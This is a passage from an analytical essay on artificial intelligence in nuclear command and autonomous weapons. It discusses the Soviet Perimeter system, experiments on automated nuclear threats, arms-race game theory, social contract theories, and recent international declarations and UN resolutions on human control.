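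Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could provoke nuclear retaliation by hitting nuclear infrastructure, and he says India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He gives no source, and public accounts support only part of the claim. Both governments acknowledged that India struck Pakistani air bases on May 10. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumors spread that India had also hit Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site, but an Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

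These accounts do not establish that India was aiming at nuclear infrastructure or that autonomous weapons chose the targets. Kimball's example is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it illustrates how close a conventional air campaign can come to a nuclear one. On the day of the strikes, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that oversees the nuclear arsenal. The defense minister, Khawaja Asif, then said no meeting had been held and none was scheduled. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that day.

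### A war that somebody else starts

Asif had been involved in a stranger nuclear incident in 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Asif warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defense ministry soon denied the story. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, treats the incident as a modern version of an old fear, catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

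During the Cold War, people mainly worried that a small or new nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war. In Johnson's scenario, a third party could provoke such a war even without nuclear weapons, by using AI to help hack the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, or to manipulate what leaders and the public believe during a crisis. Johnson thinks such tricks could succeed because people overloaded with information tend to make fast, intuitive judgments.

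Suppose two nuclear states are already exchanging fire across a border. A terrorist group releases a forged recording of a general in the first state ordering nuclear missiles out of their shelters, and thousands of fake accounts post false sightings of the trucks carrying them. The second state moves its own missiles out as a precaution. The first state's satellites detect this real movement, and the danger no longer depends on anyone believing the forgery.

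Johnson concedes that an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. AI has become much better at hacking and forgery since he wrote. Still, the 2016 hoax did not need AI, and it produced an angry post, not a nuclear alert. A third party could make an existing crisis worse with much less deception than it would need to start a war from nothing. To start one, it would have to fool several independent sources on at least one side, and keep fooling them while the two governments could call each other.

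### What Perimeter did and what people still decided

A state that doubts it could retaliate can hand part of the job to a machine. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) together describe how it was meant to work:

1. Someone activated the system.
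2. Sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to officers in a deep bunker.
5. Three officers there were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles.

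People still had to decide to switch the system on and to launch the command rockets. The officers had authority but poor information. They would have known that a bomb had exploded and that they had lost contact with the capital, but perhaps not who was responsible or whether the war was already over. Meaningful human control was therefore weak, even though people made the final decision.

Perimeter was safer than launch on warning in that it waited for an explosion, so the false satellite alarm of 1983 could not have triggered it. Soviet leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they died could also wait out an uncertain warning. But a nuclear accident that coincided with a communications failure could have registered as an attack. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which limited its value as a deterrent. The scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove* makes this objection to a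 secret doomsday machine. Some reports suggest that Perimeter still exists.

North Korea has been more open. Under its 2022 nuclear law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would start the strike or officers would carry out orders they already had.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

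In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They pointed to new weapons that reduce the time to respond, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In their view, an enemy might be tempted to attack if it could kill the president or cut off communications before an order to retaliate went out, and a machine that was certain to retaliate would remove that temptation.

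The argument rests on a real weakness, because surviving weapons are no use if nobody can order their launch. But the United States could instead protect its communications better, make more people able to give the order, or put handwritten instructions in its submarines, as Britain does. None of these needs a program that can tell a nuclear war from something that resembles one. If Sanchez is right that submarines will remain hidden for decades, an enemy that killed the president would still face hundreds of American warheads, and could not be sure that the crews would hold their fire. Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, strongly criticized the proposal, partly because a system without humans in the loop could launch by accident.

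Other states may find automation more attractive. An episode of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. Schwartz and Horowitz note that states without secure second-strike forces might see automation as protection against an attack on their leaders. Those states also tend to have weaker warning systems, so the states with the strongest motive to automate may be the least able to do it safely.

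### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments

Perimeter was for retaliation, but a state could also use automation to make threats while it attacks another country. Such threats are normally hard to believe. If Russia invaded a NATO member and threatened nuclear strikes on anyone who intervened, NATO's leaders could doubt the threat because carrying it out would ruin Russia too. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A computer that launches nuclear weapons automatically might make a threat believable in the same way, because fear of the consequences would not stop it.

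Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British participants. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin will decide whether to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that he has switched the system on.

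Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it. In the first study, each participant read only one version of the threat, and some read a third, vaguer version. The second study removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, in case such strong wording had exaggerated the effect. In the third, each member of Parliament read both versions in random order, because there were too few members to split into groups.

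| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800, in September 2023 | About 1,060, in February 2024 | 117, in October 2024 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for crossing Putin's line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
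| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first study, 20 percent of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary threat. But overall support for crossing the line was still between 42 and 47 percent.

Puzzlingly, automation made the members of Parliament less willing to intervene without changing their estimate of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), summarizes the experiments as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This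 oversimplifies the evidence, since no single result on either point appeared in all three studies.

The scenario also removes what might be the greatest obstacle to such a threat, the difficulty of convincing an adversary that the system is on. Participants learned this from their own intelligence agencies. A real government would have to work it out for itself, and a bluffing leader would make the same announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this and suggest that a demonstration or private messages could make the claim more believable. They also argue that even partial belief might be enough to make the threat more credible, but their experiments did not vary how certain participants were.

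### Credibility against an error nobody can recall

An automated threat can help deter intervention and still make nuclear war much more likely. Suppose NATO has a 47 percent chance of intervening if Putin controls the weapons and a 42 percent chance if a machine does. These figures are the highest and lowest levels of support for intervention in the first study, though support in a survey is not the probability that governments will act. Suppose also that Putin would carry out his threat one time in ten, while the machine always would. The chance of nuclear use is then 4.7 percent with Putin in control and 42 percent with the machine, about nine times as high. The machine would be as safe as Putin only if it cut the chance of intervention to 4.7 percent.

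This calculation assumes that the machine never makes a mistake. Perimeter waited for an explosion, but the machine in the Estonian scenario would launch on a warning alone. A sensor fault could therefore start a war even if NATO did not intervene, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered.

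An override would reduce the danger by letting a leader stop a mistaken launch. But it would also let the leader stop a deliberate one, and an enemy who knew this would have much less reason to believe the threat. A state that uses automation to coerce its rivals therefore can't make the system much safer without losing some credibility. A system built only for retaliation has less of this problem, because it can wait for nuclear explosions and leave the last decision to officers, as Perimeter did.

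## Why states drift into shared danger, and what a social contract between them would be

Most decisions that bring AI into weapons look sensible to the people who make them. A government that doubts its submarines are hidden adopts launch on warning, a headquarters with too few analysts buys software, and an army that plans more slowly than its rival speeds up. Critics who warn of "sleepwalking" into nuclear war mean that steps like these can add up to a danger nobody chose.

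The image of sleepwalking into war owes much to histories of the First World War. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) portrayed Europe's leaders in 1914 as watchful but blind to the horror they were about to cause. Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, wrote in a review for Scroll.in that sleepwalking into a war among today's great powers "could well be terminal". Waslekar applies the image more to the public than to leaders. He told Imaginize World that "the whole world is asleep", because people worry only about what appears on their screens.

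### How separate steps add up

Drift can happen inside one government. Suppose an office approves any program whose chance of causing a serious false report is no more than 1 percent a year. With twenty such programs, failing independently, the chance of at least one serious false report in a given year could reach 18 percent, even though nobody approved that level of risk. But a government can fix this alone by looking at all its programs together, as Shanahan recommends, so this kind of drift doesn't support the premise that states acting separately will fail to correct the problem.

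Drift between governments is harder to stop. If one army cuts its planning time from two days to three hours, its commanders benefit, but the rival's leaders have less time to think. When the army reviews the change, it will count the benefit but probably not the loss, which falls on another country. The rival then does the same. Both governments may end up less safe, even if each was right about the benefit of every step it took.

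The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition in which each power is adding AI to its nuclear infrastructure "at speed". The three have not agreed on what meaningful human control means in practice, and most of the treaties that once rewarded restraint are gone. The point about treaties is well founded, but the claim about speed goes beyond the public evidence, which is limited outside the United States.

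### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when a treaty is needed to stop this kind of drift. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their use of AI in weapons or to automate. The scores are invented, and a higher score is better for the state that gets it.

| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
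| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both automate | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one automates | 4 for the automator, 1 for the other | 3 for the automator, 1 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a state's rival holds back from automating, the state scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If the rival automates, the state scores 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Automating is one point better either way, so both states automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Trust would not help, because even a state certain its rival would hold back would do better by automating.

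A penalty of more than one point for automating would make restraint a state's better choice whatever its rival did. The penalty would have to be larger if cheating were hard to detect. If only half of cheats were caught, it would have to be more than two points.

No world court could reliably impose such a penalty on a nuclear power, but states can punish each other by ending their own restraint. A state that cheats scores 4 instead of 3 until its rival responds, and then 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If the rival responds after one round, cheating brings no net gain as long as there is at least a 50 percent chance, after each round, that another will follow. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the chance must be at least 71 percent. The threat fails if the cheater expects an advantage so great that the rival could never respond, which is what governments fear about a disarming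 first strike.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Here a state whose rival restrains scores 4 by restraining and only 3 by automating, so it has no reason to cheat. It automates only if it thinks the rival will. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, the average scores are:

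- Restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- Automate: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better if *p* is more than one half. Nobody has to punish anyone, but each state needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will restrain itself too. Inspections, open budgets or years of kept promises could provide this.

Assurance can still be hard to get. If a state that showed restraint alone would lose its ability to retaliate, and so scored −5 instead of 1, restraint would be its better choice only if it were more than 87.5 percent sure that its rival would show restraint too. Assurance is harder to get when more states are involved. Suppose restraint paid off only when all nine nuclear states showed it. A state that was 80 percent sure of restraint from each of the other eight could be only 17 percent sure of restraint from all of them, assuming they decide independently.

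### Which game the nuclear powers are playing

The two games can look the same from the outside, because frightened states automate in both. Kritski and Almeida (2026) write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing both recognize the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. That worry is consistent with either game. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what each government would do if it were certain of the other's restraint.

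Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt probably depends on the task. The Pentagon wants its forces to decide faster than the enemy's, so it would have reason to automate conventional targeting even if China did not, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A state that adopts launch on warning because it fears losing its missiles would often prefer not to need it, which is closer to the stag hunt.

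Perhaps neither game applies to the decision to launch. Singer argued in AI Frontiers that leaders would refuse to give this power to a machine, for reasons that hold whatever their rivals do. If he is right, a treaty against machine launch decisions would be easy to sign but change little, except for a state that fears the sudden death of its leaders. The treaty would have more effect, and meet more resistance, if it also covered targeting and warning.

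### The objection that nobody is asleep

Many officials know about these dangers, and those who accept the risk do so knowingly rather than sleepwalking into it. Shanahan warned about AI in nuclear command in 2019, while he was running the Pentagon's AI center. Russian military writers discuss design errors, and Congress has legislated on the subject. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders bypassed warnings about old target data before the strike on the school in Minab.

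Even the leaders of 1914 may have known what they were risking. According to an aide's diary, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called his policy that July a leap in the dark. Türk uses the sleepwalking image but also says that war is always a choice and that people knew enough to avoid the war of 1914.

The objection is right about many individuals, but it doesn't defeat the argument about drift, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma can understand the whole table and still end up with 2 points each. The objection does change the remedy. A good report might be enough to stop officials who are unaware of the danger, but another warning will do little if they understand it and go ahead because their rivals will. In that case, somebody has to change the rewards. Sleepwalking better describes cases where no single official understands the whole situation, like the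 chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship.

A government might also be right to accept a slightly higher chance of accidental nuclear war in exchange for a much lower chance of losing a conventional one. But smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war could ruin harvests around the world, killing many people in countries that had no part in the decision. They could object that nobody asked for their consent, and consent is the subject of social contract theory.

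### Hobbes, Kant and Rawls

Social contract theorists judge political power by asking what free people would agree to. The contract is usually a thought experiment. Three of the best-known versions differ on who agrees, what they give up and who enforces the agreement.

| | Who consents | What each gives up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes, *Leviathan* (1651) | Individuals, with one another | The right to protect themselves by whatever means they choose | A sovereign with power over all of them |
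| Immanuel Kant, *Perpetual Peace* (1795) | Free states | War as a way to settle disputes and, in time, standing armies | No higher power; the states form a voluntary league |
| John Rawls, *The Law of Peoples* (1999) | Peoples, through representatives who don't know how strong their own people are | War for any purpose except self-defense or stopping grave abuses of human rights | The peoples themselves, through criticism, sanctions and sometimes force |

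Hobbes thought that without a common power, even peaceful people would have reason to attack first, for fear that others would. Promises alone would not stop them, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His sovereign would punish those who broke their promises, a penalty missing from the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes noticed that kings also live without a common power and keep their weapons pointed at each other. He didn't propose a sovereign over them, partly because their subjects could still work and prosper behind the borders. That reason is much weaker now that a missile can cross any border in half an hour.

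Kant rejected a world state, which he expected to become a despotism and then collapse. He wanted a league that would protect each member's freedom without ruling over it. He also argued that citizens who have to fight in a war and pay for it will hesitate before agreeing to one. Until there was peace, he wanted states to avoid methods that would make later trust impossible, such as sending assassins. Secretly corrupting a rival's warning satellites might be a modern example.

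Rawls asked what principles the representatives of free peoples would choose if they did not know their own people's size, wealth or military strength. He thought they would agree to keep treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, respect human rights and limit how they fight. His contract does not require disarmament, because he thought liberal peoples needed to keep some nuclear weapons to hold off "outlaw states", which refuse to follow these principles.

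### A contract without a sovereign

Hobbes's contract doesn't transfer to nuclear states, because no power exists that could force them to obey and none of them would agree to create one. Kant's league could work where states would cooperate if they were assured that the others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by cheating whatever the others do, the league's members would have to punish cheaters, and they could do so only if they noticed the cheating in time.

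Waslekar doubts that such a league is enough. In an excerpt from *A World Without War* on Scroll.in, he calls Kant's idea "a pious hope" and argues that states treat international bodies as markets where they bargain for their national interests. His example is Japan, which he says quit the League of Nations when it wanted to attack Manchuria. Japan actually left in 1933, over a year after it invaded, when the League had criticized the invasion, but the example still shows that a league can't stop a member from leaving. Waslekar's main exception is the European Union, whose members found a common purpose and stopped fighting each other.

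Waslekar therefore proposes a contract among people instead of states. The Global Governance Forum's *Supranational Institutions*, another excerpt from the book, describes a new body in which states would have no representatives and could not nominate anyone. Its decisions would bind states, but only on "civilizational matters", meaning threats to humanity's survival. It would eventually have a court and a world parliament. Waslekar recognizes that seats based on population would let the largest countries dominate, and that countries without national elections might refuse to hold global ones. He points to the European Parliament, where small countries get more seats per person than large ones, as a possible model.

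A world parliament would give a voice to people whom governments ignore, but Waslekar doesn't explain convincingly why nuclear states would obey it. He relies on the "moral unity" of the world's people to persuade powerful governments. A government that would not let its rivals inspect its weapons is unlikely to accept orders about them from a parliament it did not help create. Türk reads the book as describing an idea and a process of change more than a contract. On that reading, the plan no longer depends on nuclear states accepting a world parliament, but it is also less clear what anyone would have to do.

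### Companies and people without nuclear weapons

Companies have no separate place in the classic theories, because their governments can already bind them by law. This was mostly enough for nuclear warheads, since governments own them and are the only customers. AI is harder to fit into these theories because a company may sell the same model to schools and armies, and may understand the model's weaknesses better than any official. The company may also want stricter limits than its government does, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

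On July 29, 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that they could be close to automating AI research. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Clarke calls the request vague, and it does not concern weapons specifically. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to make such a request, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors and so has reason to want a government to slow everybody.

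States could extend a contract to such companies through national laws. Those laws would do much less about a model that anyone can download, because the company that built it can't take back the copies.

People in countries without nuclear weapons are the hardest group to include in a social contract. Nine of the United Nations' 193 members have these weapons. Someone choosing the rules without knowing which country she represented, as in Rawls's thought experiment, would have less than a 5 percent chance of representing one of the nine. She would have little reason to accept a higher risk of nuclear war so that another country could plan its strikes faster.

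Counting people instead of countries makes the result less clear, since nearly half of humanity lives in the nine countries with nuclear weapons. About thirty other countries rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and their representatives might vote with the nine nuclear states.

Countries that reject nuclear weapons have a treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Karim reported that AI came up at a forum held ahead of the treaty's first review conference. Campaigners can still put pressure on governments from outside. Waslekar's favorite example is the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against landmines, for which Jody Williams shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it. Public pressure produced a widely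 accepted rule, but it did not keep some of the governments that felt most threatened in the treaty.

### Who has asked for a contract over AI weapons

The phrase "social contract" comes mostly from Waslekar and his circle. The signers of the Normandy Manifesto asked for a "New Global Contract" in 2019, and Waslekar's book uses the phrase "global social contract for humankind". The manifesto also inspired a quieter dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Strategic Foresight Group (2025) ran from 2022 to 2024 among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

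Waslekar's most specific proposal, written with former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, has four measures. Countries would phase out nuclear weapons by a set date. A global convention would prohibit the use of AI and other new technologies to "empower any weapons of mass destruction" and also cover lethal autonomous weapons. Countries would gradually cut military spending, and great powers would get an effective way to settle their conflicts.

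The package is based on a United Nations resolution from December 1961, in which the General Assembly unanimously supported principles for disarmament. American and Soviet envoys had negotiated those principles the year the Berlin Wall went up, which is good evidence that bitter rivals can agree on principles. But that agreement did not lead to a general disarmament treaty. The two governments could not agree on whether inspectors should check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed.

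Waslekar insists that the four measures be considered together, since countries will want terrible weapons for as long as they feel unsafe. Linking them would give a government that objected to any one measure a reason to reject the convention on AI as well, though he may be right about the causes of arms races. In a more practical 2025 article on AI and nuclear war, he suggested that China could start talks with the United States and Russia, and that neutral countries such as Turkey and Saudi Arabia could prepare the way.

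Other writers ask for something similar. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, urged world leaders to talk to each other and settle "what machines must not be allowed to decide".

### The Rome Declaration

The closest thing to a draft of such a contract is *Humanity at the Threshold*, commonly called the Rome Declaration, although it does not use the words "social contract". It came from the Nobel laureates' meeting at the Vatican in July 2026, which brought together more than 200 people, including specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over a dozen laureates signed it in Rome on July 16, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026).

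The signers' demands on nuclear weapons go well beyond the treaty against "reckless integration" of AI. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants nuclear states to:

- keep the final decision to launch away from automated systems;
- review their forces for weaknesses that would let AI manipulate them;
- lower alert levels, give leaders more time and move away from launch on warning;
- prevent cyberattacks on nuclear command systems; and
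- negotiate the elimination of all nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

They also want AI companies to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models don't follow them. Governments and companies should make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI. Nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement unless people can monitor the process and stop it.

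The signers' proposal has much of the substance of a social contract, because governments and companies would both accept limits for the sake of people who "do not have access or control over such technologies". Although the signers mention verification and outside evaluations, they name no enforcer and don't say what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

Several of the demands don't need a contract. A state can review its own forces without waiting for anyone else, and one that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can also give up launch on warning on its own. A slowdown in AI does need one, because each country would fear that the others were continuing in secret. The declaration lists both kinds of measure together, which could give governments an excuse to delay the ones they could take immediately.

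The word "reckless" is also a problem, since every government will describe its own use of AI as careful. SIPRI (2025) found that no dedicated framework governed AI in nuclear systems. A treaty could fill that gap, but only if negotiators replaced "reckless" with specific tasks. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules.

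The published versions of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly declaration also differ. One includes a request for nuclear states to "strengthen strategic stability", a goal that supporters of nuclear deterrence share, but the text on The Elders' website omits that phrase. People who want to make deterrence safer and people who want to abolish it can agree on most of the listed measures, but not on their purpose.

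### António Guterres and Pope Leo XIV

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has concentrated on autonomous weapons. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6, 2026, he called machines that take a life without human control and judgment "morally repugnant", the phrase the Normandy group had used. He wants international law to ban them. The same day, he warned that people alive now may be the last who can decide how humans and machines will live together, according to Common Dreams.

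Most drones still have a human pilot or a target that a person chose. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the statement in UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a report on the speech, that killer robots are already the norm on the battlefield. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, was more careful in October, when he said AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", including in the nuclear domain, according to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

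A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would leave out much of what worries Geiss. Critics of Guterres's speech pointed to Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI to produce targets far faster than people could. Officers still ordered the attacks, so a ban on weapons without human control might not have applied.

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, opposes a ban for another reason. He argues that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that a weapon with no intelligence is scarier. This is a fair point about landmines, which can't tell a soldier from a child. It is weaker against Guterres's proposal, which would still allow a smart weapon if a person controlled its use of force. The United States, Russia and Israel have resisted negotiating a binding ban, but ministers and UN officials called for talks to begin in November 2026, according to the Future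 of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

Pope Leo XIV is more concerned with who makes the decisions. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). He called for a global effort to regulate AI to protect human dignity and promote a just peace. Clarke reports that the pope urged governments, citizens and AI builders not to leave the most important choices to technology elites alone. The laureates took the phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" from him and rejected the belief that lasting security can depend on fear.

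Neither man commands an army that matters to a nuclear power, so neither can supply the force that Hobbes thought was needed to uphold a contract. They can influence what citizens will tolerate, which is closer to the role Kant gave the public. Religious groups have also given survivors of nuclear attacks a place in the debate. Katsuko Tanaka, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, took part in a disarmament meeting in Assisi in October, as Asagiri describes in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint* (2026).

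Kritski and Almeida think fear can be useful. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope for. They note that public fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control, and similar concern led to the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Fear can also lead a state to automate its weapons if it fears its rival more than its own machines.

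### Realism and deterrence

Realists, who think that states must put their own survival first because nobody else will protect them, expect little from any of these appeals. John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that international institutions mostly reflect what the strongest states want and have little influence of their own. On this view, the great powers will sign an agreement on AI only if it doesn't require them to give up anything they value. If it does, those that obey will fall behind those that cheat.

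This is a strong reply to Waslekar's world parliament, but a weaker one to a limited agreement that serves each side's interests, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A state that can't protect itself from accidental nuclear war without its rival's help has a selfish reason to cooperate. Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of modern realism, even came to believe that nuclear weapons had made a world state necessary, though he saw no quick way to create one.

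Defenders of nuclear deterrence object to a different part of the appeals. They credit the fear of mutual destruction with preventing a third world war and worry that removing it would make large conventional wars more likely. Some would use AI to strengthen deterrence, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed with their automated American response system.

The absence of nuclear war so far can't show that deterrence is safe enough to rely on indefinitely, even if AI changes nothing. Rival nuclear powers have faced each other for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3 percent every year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 10 percent. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, it would have been 46 percent, so the record is quite compatible with a risk that high. But a 1 percent yearly risk adds up to a 55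 percent chance of nuclear war over the next 80 years.

AI will probably make some difference. Kimball argues that it adds new uncertainties to an already uncertain practice. In Carnegie Council's *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach similarly criticized supporters of autonomous weapons for continuing the escalating logic of Cold War deterrence without understanding how such weapons would change war. He also thinks meaningful human control of these weapons appears impossible. If he is right, a treaty requiring such control would amount to a complete ban, which the military powers would resist even more.

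Supporters of deterrence can still favor some agreements. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that even enemies who threaten each other with nuclear weapons share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. Someone who accepts this argument could reject the laureates' call for abolition but support their demands for lower alert levels, more time for leaders to decide, and human control over every launch.

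## What states have agreed so far

States have made promises about AI and weapons in four forms: statements of national policy, joint statements, United Nations General Assembly resolutions, and treaties. Treaties are the strongest in law, and a statement by one government is usually the weakest. Their practical effect can differ from their legal strength, because a government may keep a promise it made alone if that suits it, and ignore a resolution it voted against.

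### Promises about nuclear launch

No treaty deals specifically with AI in nuclear command. The table shows the main promises that states have published instead.

| Date | Who made it | Form | Key words | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Joint paper about their policies | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
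| November 16, 2024 | United States and China | A sentence in each government's account of a meeting | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Whether warning, analysis and planning are part of the decision |
| December 1, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution without legal force | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | What oversight requires, and for which systems |
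| May 2026 | Russia | Report on its own policy | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Which tasks machines may do |

The three Western powers promised more than China or Russia, because their wording also covers "informing" a decision. But they described this as long-standing policy, so the promise didn't commit them to any change. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), Britain made a narrower promise to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. A prime minister would still have political control even if software supplied all the information behind the decision.

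Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their promise about nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima, Peru. They signed no joint document, but the Arms Control Association quotes the same sentence from both governments' accounts. That sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the false warnings from software that might influence it. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

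### What Trump and Xi said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the fall of 2026, and most of what they agreed is known only from officials' statements. After their September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After a second meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

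Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

If Bessent is right, the new promise covers far more decisions than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear use. It may also require less, since an officer who approves a target every ninety seconds is "involved" in each decision. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise.

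The channel for incidents may prove more useful. When a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, a call to Beijing might have raised doubts about the report in time. But the channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The UN resolution on nuclear command

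The most formal text on the subject is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 80/23, 2025). Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft, according to UN records. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated the weapons. It urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI systems would "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation and creates no legal duty.

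The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The vote more likely took place on October 31 than on November 6, the date given in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). United Nations records show that the committee voted on other nuclear drafts on October 31, and a Japanese news report from November 1, reproduced in TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, already gave the result.

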